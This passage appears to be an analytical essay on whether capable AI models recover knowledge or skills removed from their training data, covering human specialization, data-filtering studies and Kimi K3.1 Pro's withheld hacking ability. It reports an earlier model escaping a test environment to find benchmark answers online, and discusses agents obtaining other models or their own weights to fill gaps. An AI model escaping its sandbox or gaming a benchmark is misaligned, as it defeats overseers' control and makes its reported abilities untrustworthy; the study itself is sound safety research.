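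These cases show that one ability can develop far beyond the others, but the abilities involved make them less useful as a model for a mathematical AI. The usual areas are music, art, mechanical or spatial skill, mathematics and calendar calculation (naming the weekday of any given date). Mathematics here typically means fast mental arithmetic. Arithmetic and calendar calculation follow fixed rules that a pocket computer can apply, so evidence from these two skills adds little to what specialized AI systems have already shown. Research mathematics also requires choosing problems, reading other people's work and inventing concepts.

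The same paper on social responsiveness reports that autistic people with special abilities tend to have better social skills than those without, so savants are not evidence that talent requires social weakness.

### Chess masters and transfer

Expertise is better evidence than talent that abilities can be narrow. Chess masters and expert musicians are on average more intelligent than other people, but experiments give only limited support to the idea that chess and music train the mind in general. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) examined experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, and then tested their other abilities. The average gains were small to moderate, and smaller in the better-designed experiments.

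The most important design feature is an active control group, in which children spend the same time on another new activity. Without one, the excitement of a new program or extra attention from adults can look like an effect of chess. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, reports that music, video games and memory training have an effect close to zero on abilities unlike those trained when the comparison is with active control groups. Few chess experiments have used such groups, but those that have suggest the same. The most likely reason chess masters are bright is that brighter people more often become chess masters.

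*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* connects these results to the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth's old theory that learning transfers between two tasks to the extent that they share elements. Geometry helps with calculus because they have many elements in common, and chess has few in common with either.

Training in one domain seems to transfer more in language models than in people. Practice at the number game Countdown greatly improved one model's score on a hard mathematics exam, and teaching people chess has never produced a comparable gain. The theory of shared elements may explain both cases, because most schoolchildren already have the habits that the game taught the model, such as checking a step and going back, before they learn chess. If so, transfer should shrink once a model has these habits, and later training of a capable model might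 be as narrow in its effects as chess lessons are. Nobody has shown this for the largest models.

### Why people specialize

If expertise mostly doesn't transfer between domains, much of the unevenness in adults' abilities should come from what they practiced. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. They separated each score into a part that all the tests shared and a part specific to one subject. At the start of kindergarten, the specific part explained almost none of the variation in mathematics scores. By fourth grade it explained about 17%, while the shared part still explained about 70%.

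This fits investment theory, which holds that people invest a general ability in particular subjects according to their interests and surroundings. The study didn't assign children different amounts of practice, so other lasting differences between them may have contributed to the result. It also found some evidence that knowledge of a subject can make up for lower general ability, mainly in reading and science. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build an AI that is strong in one domain without being a strong general reasoner.

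Time is the most obvious limit on people. A student who spends an evening on algebra can't spend it with friends. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 50 years would read about 2.2 billion words. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which, at roughly three-quarters of a word each, is over 5,000 times as much. The experiments with mixed domains also showed that adding one subject to a model's training need not take much away from another. Developers do have limited budgets, and small networks have limited room for facts, but a large model won't be bad with people merely because it was also trained on mathematics.

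People also specialize because some things interest them more than others. A language model doesn't choose its pretraining text, so the developer's choice of data takes the place of interest. The developer has far more control over this material than a parent or teacher has over a child's experience. A developer can train a model on theorems alone, while even the most solitary mathematician grew up in a family, went to school and learned to speak by talking to people. In principle, this makes a much larger gap between strong and weak domains possible in an AI than in any person.

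Rewards can be narrow for both human specialists and AI models. Universities promote mathematicians for their theorems, so a mathematician can neglect charm and still succeed. A developer can likewise reward only correct proofs during reinforcement learning. Pretraining is harder to restrict, because it rewards a model for predicting every kind of text in its training data. Predicting the next line of a quarrel or a sales letter is easier with some understanding of what each person wants. So a developer who pretrains a model on ordinary text has already rewarded a lot of social understanding before starting to reward only mathematics.

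The last cause is biological. Human brains evolved for social life, and Navarro and colleagues describe a network of brain regions that becomes active when someone works out another person's point of view. This gives most mathematicians basic social ability without study. If the network develops differently in a few people, that may also explain how they can be excellent at abstract reasoning and still find social situations hard. A language model inherits no social ability and must learn about people from its data, so removing the data about people could leave it with less social understanding than almost any person has. But if that data is kept, there is no reason to expect the social weakness some gifted people have, because a model learns about people and about algebra through the same training process.

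In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to picturing AI as a gifted nerd. They write that charisma, like engineering skill, comes from the brain, and that by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. On that scale, an awkward mathematician and a charming politician are almost equal. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI good at mathematics will be socially inept. But it doesn't show that the two abilities must come together, because defining intelligence to include charisma doesn't establish what a particular kind of training will produce.

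### A skill not learned and a skill out of reach

A mathematician who is bad at handling people may never have learned how, or may be unable to learn. These can look the same from the outside, but they have very different implications for safety. Someone who never learned could improve with practice, perhaps quickly. A third possibility is that the mathematician understands people perfectly well but has no interest in dealing with them.

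Much of this skill seems to be learned. Völker (2020), in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, tested 188 students and found that their ability to recognize, understand and manage emotions was related mainly to acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Völker suggests these abilities may depend on accumulating relevant experience. The sample was small and the study measured only correlations, but Bryan and Mayer cite training programs that improved how people behave toward others.

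Filtering produces an AI of the first kind. As in the biology experiments, the model lacks the filtered knowledge but keeps its general ability to learn. Nobody has found a way to make a capable model permanently unable to learn one chosen subject. In people, such an inability usually has a developmental cause that no teacher chose, so developers have no method to copy from gifted specialists.

Great mathematical ability doesn't require great social ability, and this original point of the comparison still holds at high levels of capability. People have demonstrated it up to the highest level humans reach, and nothing in the research suggests that it stops being true above that level. As with people, an AI's strengths also depend on data and reward, which developers control more tightly than any school does.

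Gifted people's uneven abilities come largely from limits of time and from biology that a model doesn't share, so we can't assume that a similar gap will appear in a model by itself. Human specialists are also a poor guide to how weak a model would be in its weaker domains. If a model is far above the best mathematicians and has a tilt as large as theirs, its social skill could still be better than most people's. A developer who wants that skill to be low in absolute terms has to keep it low deliberately, and has to consider that a very capable model may quickly learn what it was never taught.

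## Would a more capable model fill in what its training left out?

Earlier experiments measured most of these gaps soon after training, in models that had no chance to learn the missing material. A model in ordinary use may have a search engine and a computer to run programs, and it may work on one task for days. Later models will make better use of these tools and the extra time. Long before anyone could test this, people argued about whether a gap could persist under these conditions.

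### Two theories of high ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a more capable model to fill the gaps left by its training. They argue that solving a hard new problem means noticing what stands in the way, finding missing information and dropping an approach that isn't working. These habits aren't specific to any subject, so training that rewards a system for solving hard problems will strengthen them whatever the problems are about. The system can then use them to learn what its training left out. The best evidence for this view is the human species. Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for doing physics, but people with brains shaped by toolmaking and life in groups eventually reached the Moon.

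One reader made the same argument against data filtering in a discussion with O'Brien (2026), who led the *Deep Ignorance* project. The reader expected a model to reconstruct missing knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere. A developer could then prevent the reconstruction only by removing whole sciences from the training data or by damaging the model's ability to reason. The reader compared this to a problem in Soares's essay *Deep Deceptiveness*, which argues that an AI could build deception from ordinary problem-solving steps.

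This argument leaves out the time, work and evidence needed to learn new facts. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but none of them knew that germs cause disease. Finding out took microscopes, medical records and many generations of work. General ability made the discovery possible, but thinking alone could not have supplied the facts. The argument is also hard to test on current models because it sets no threshold for how good at hard problems a system must be before its skills apply everywhere.

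K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the main alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes very advanced AI as a growing collection of services, and objects to picturing it as the mind of a single goal-directed agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Researchers make one by choosing a problem, defining the possible solutions, stating an objective and running an optimizer.

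The best case for Drexler's view is that AI can automate this work too. If AI systems can build a new specialist whenever someone needs one, AI as a whole can do everything people ask of it, even if no single system can. Airlines already work this way, since pilots don't also have to design engines. A reply to O'Brien records that Sarah Edwards, a British member of Parliament, made a similar point at a hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026. She asked why developers need to train models on everything if the public sector will use them for very specific tasks.

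But a bounded task may still require broad knowledge. Sotala counts superhuman translation as a service, even though it requires a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science. A system that translates virology papers well must know a lot of virology. Limiting its job to translation leaves that knowledge in the weights, so Drexler's proposal mostly concerns abilities that are present but unused. And if a collection of services can build new services, it can fill any gap in what it does.

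By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train one model in hundreds of domains together, and reports gains in all of them.

### Inferring the missing facts

A model may be able to work out a missing fact from related ones during training. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration. A language model was fine-tuned only on distances between known cities and an unnamed city labeled with a number. Three distances are enough to fix a point on a map. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned whether a coin was biased from examples of individual flips. The effect was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

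The experiment made inference fairly easy because all the training examples concerned the hidden fact. In a filtered training set, any hints remain only by accident, scattered among millions of documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passes a filter. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

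Models of biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, provide a more realistic test. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left some viruses out of its training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes two ways researchers partly recovered the missing abilities. A little further training on related material improved the model's performance on what the filter had removed. Even without this training, the model's internal activity contained some information useful for the filtered tasks.

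The recovered abilities were weak. On one test, the model's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real values, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. They also found that the filtered model's internal activity was about as informative as that of a model trained on unfiltered data. But the unfiltered model was much smaller and had a different design, so this comparison can't show how much the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained matching protein models with and without viral data, and found a clear deficit in those trained without it.

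A model that infers a fact during training needs no extra time to work it out when someone uses the model. Such inference is less reliable, though, because the model may have learned a vague or mistaken version of the fact and has no source to check it against.

### Looking them up

A model can fill a gap more directly by searching for the missing information. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), the filtered biology models answered questions nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the relevant summary. O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness, arguing that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

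O'Brien now thinks he based his earlier view too heavily on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, but he still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent that can look up a missing fact may, unlike a search engine, also do the work that requires it.

Search still takes time and adds errors. A model has trouble choosing search terms and recognizing bad sources in a subject whose vocabulary it has never learned. The text it retrieves must also fit in its context, the text it can take into account at once. That limit has become less restrictive, since Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, or several long books.

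A developer can monitor a model's searches or turn them off, as long as the controls hold. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that an earlier Moonshot model, K3, escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can connect the model to any tools they choose. *Deep Ignorance* also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal processing to fail on a dangerous subject. This gave some protection against information supplied in the prompt, but none of the defenses it tested withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model.

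### Deriving them from first principles

A model can work out a missing fact by reasoning if that fact follows from others it knows. AlphaZero could learn chess from the rules alone because the rules determine which moves are good. Mythos-class models also beat specialized protein models by reasoning, but they presumably relied on related biology they already knew.

In principle, a sufficiently capable model could rederive every existing technology, since people did it once, but people used experiments as well as reasoning. For example, nobody can deduce from general chemistry how long a particular cell culture takes to grow. A model that lacks such facts can narrow down the possibilities but then has to guess.

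Small uncertainties add up over a long project. Suppose a project succeeds only if several independent choices are all correct, and a failure doesn't reveal which choice was wrong.

| Chance of getting each choice right | All 10 right | All 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

A model that can reason its way to the right choice 80% of the time would seem quite knowledgeable on a written test, but it would complete a project that depends on ten such choices only about one time in nine. If it guesses afresh on each attempt, it will need about nine attempts on average. That takes nine minutes if an attempt is a one-minute program run, but nine months if it is a month of laboratory work.

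The example is simplified, since a real model can learn from its failures or repeat the same mistake, but it shows why a gap may last longer in biology than in software. In software, a model can run its code and find out almost at once whether it worked, so it can make up for a missing fact by trial and error.

### Training or building another system

A model that can't acquire an ability itself may be able to produce a system that has it. GPT-6.2 already relied on specialized programs for the parts of protein design it did less well. If no suitable program exists, an AI agent could train one. O'Brien reports no problems using Claude Fable to manage and monitor training runs for his research, although its safeguards interfere with some work on making the hardware faster.

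The computing costs can be low. Retraining a *Deep Ignorance* model, for example, would cost an estimated $50. Training a model of that size from scratch costs tens of thousands of dollars. An agent might not need to train anything, because it could download a general model trained on unfiltered data and use its answers.

For this route, the agent needs internet access, money or computing power, and either suitable training data or someone else's model. To retrain itself, it would also need its own weights, which developers of closed models try to protect. It would then have to rely on a system whose answers it couldn't judge well. Fable managed training runs, which suggests that current agents have many of the engineering skills. But O'Brien chose the experiments, so his experience doesn't show that a model would notice a gap in its own abilities and try to fill it.

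### Does filtering work in frontier models?

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that filtering is attractive because neither a jailbreak nor a theft of the weights will reveal dangerous knowledge that a model doesn't have.

However, Anthropic found that removing only information directly about these weapons had relatively small effects. Broader filtering had mixed results. Jerry Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but that success would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training.

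O'Brien replied that the post left out most of what other researchers would need to judge it. He asked how thorough the filter was, how much harmless knowledge was lost with the dangerous knowledge, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or long tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

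These details could change the conclusion. A filter that leaves a model near chance on multiple-choice questions might make little difference to a long task if the model can look up what it needs, in which case both men could be right about their own tests.

Anthropic's published 2025 experiment, by Chen and colleagues, sounds more positive than Jerry Wei's account, but its filter left about two-thirds of the model's above-chance performance in place. A researcher could reasonably call that reduction a promising first result, while a safety team that needed the model to give attackers no help could call it small.

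OpenAI also had discouraging results with its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective for that model. The paper adds that developers' reports often omit how much data they filtered and how much compute they used to do it. So the most negative evidence comes from companies with large models, while the most detailed comes from much smaller models.

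O'Brien also proposed a way to keep the scientific benefits. A developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then split it into two versions. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. Registered specialists would get a copy with further training on the removed material. Rathi and Radford suggested a very similar arrangement. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities. GRAM's modules would provide both versions from one model.

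Two versions of the model would answer the objection that filtering harms science, but the general version could still use search to look up dangerous information. Another participant in the discussion went further, arguing that even after perfect filtering, a developer would need to monitor the model or train it not to do this, and that if those safeguards worked, the filter would be unnecessary.

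That conclusion follows only if the other safeguards are nearly perfect. If monitoring misses one dangerous request in a hundred, it still matters whether the model can answer that request without help. The objection is also weaker when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, because the developer may control its tools. Jerry Wei himself did not rule out filtering out papers on how to control AI systems, and those papers have few other uses for most people.

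By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more pessimistic about models whose weights are public. He writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and he worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture". He wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it from a prompt. He thinks these methods will need new science, not just more spending on known techniques.

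### Why do the results seem to conflict?

Rathi and Radford found that, among small models, filtering medical content out of the training data worked better on larger ones. But Claude Opus 5 was much better at hacking than its predecessor, although Anthropic avoided training either model on cyber tasks.

Part of the conflict disappears when we distinguish relative from absolute ability. Filtered models also improved at the missing subject as they grew, but more slowly than ordinary models, so they could fall further behind while still getting better. Avoiding practice on cyber tasks is also a much milder intervention than removing a subject from the pretraining text.

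A third explanation is that developers can withhold facts more easily than skills built from other skills. Filtering out medical texts can remove most medical facts because few other texts contain them. Hacking, however, consists largely of reading code, tracing errors and planning, which a model learns from ordinary programming. Michaud and colleagues found the same effect in an artificial task, where networks that had practiced the parts of a skill learned the whole skill far more easily.

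### A large-scale test of withheld hacking skill

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is the best public test of this explanation in a large model. Moonshot started from K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and gave it much more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during this work. It attributed the rise to security material in the text used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

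Moonshot removed both for the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with some of their normal protections turned on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice.

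| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5 |

The score rose by 57.2 points over K3 without the removal and by 47.7 points, or 83% as much, with it. The removal's effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. By either measure, the released model was far better at writing exploits than its predecessor. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak" and suggests that Moonshot could be accused of using filtering to look safer than it is.

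If hacking consists mostly of other skills, we would expect a more capable model to fill in what its training left out. Moonshot blamed the security data for the rise in hacking ability, but most of the rise remained after the company removed that data. Either the removal missed a lot of relevant material, or general training supplied most of the skill. The released model was strong at coding, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot gives no coding score for the version with the security data, so we can't tell how much coding ability, if any, was lost in the removal.

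The test can't show what filtering from the start would have done, because K3 had already finished pretraining and solved a third of the tasks before the new training began. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering was much less effective when it started partway through pretraining, and Moonshot started even later. The published results also don't show how much fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points, which matters because anyone can download the model.

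### Facts that the rest of the data implies

The distinction between facts and composed skills doesn't fit every result. Lisp is a skill, but GRAM removed it far more thoroughly than it removed cybersecurity, because the model could learn little of Lisp's notation from other data.

Anthropic's experience with biology and chemistry is harder to explain, because if facts are easy to withhold, removing information directly about weapons should have had a large effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a similar pattern across several studies, in which filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gave more durable protection than filtering out niche scientific topics.

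A better explanation may be how much of the missing subject a model can work out from the remaining data. Removing all of medicine leaves text that implies few of the missing facts, but removing a niche topic leaves closely related material in place. For example, the viruses missing from Evo 2's data had relatives in the data used to retrain it. Hacking is an extreme case, because most of the skills it requires are part of ordinary programming and running an attempt quickly shows whether it worked.

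If this is right, better reasoning will close some gaps much sooner than others. A more capable model can infer more from the same data, so it should first recover narrow topics and skills that combine simpler ones. Large collections of facts that can't be inferred from anything else should stay missing longest, particularly if they are hard to find online and slow to test by experiment.

The evidence for this ordering comes from very different models. The largest medical models had 1.8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many. A direct test would remove a field of facts and a composed skill from the same training data, then compare the two gaps at several model sizes. O'Brien wrote in the exchange with Jerry Wei that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power.
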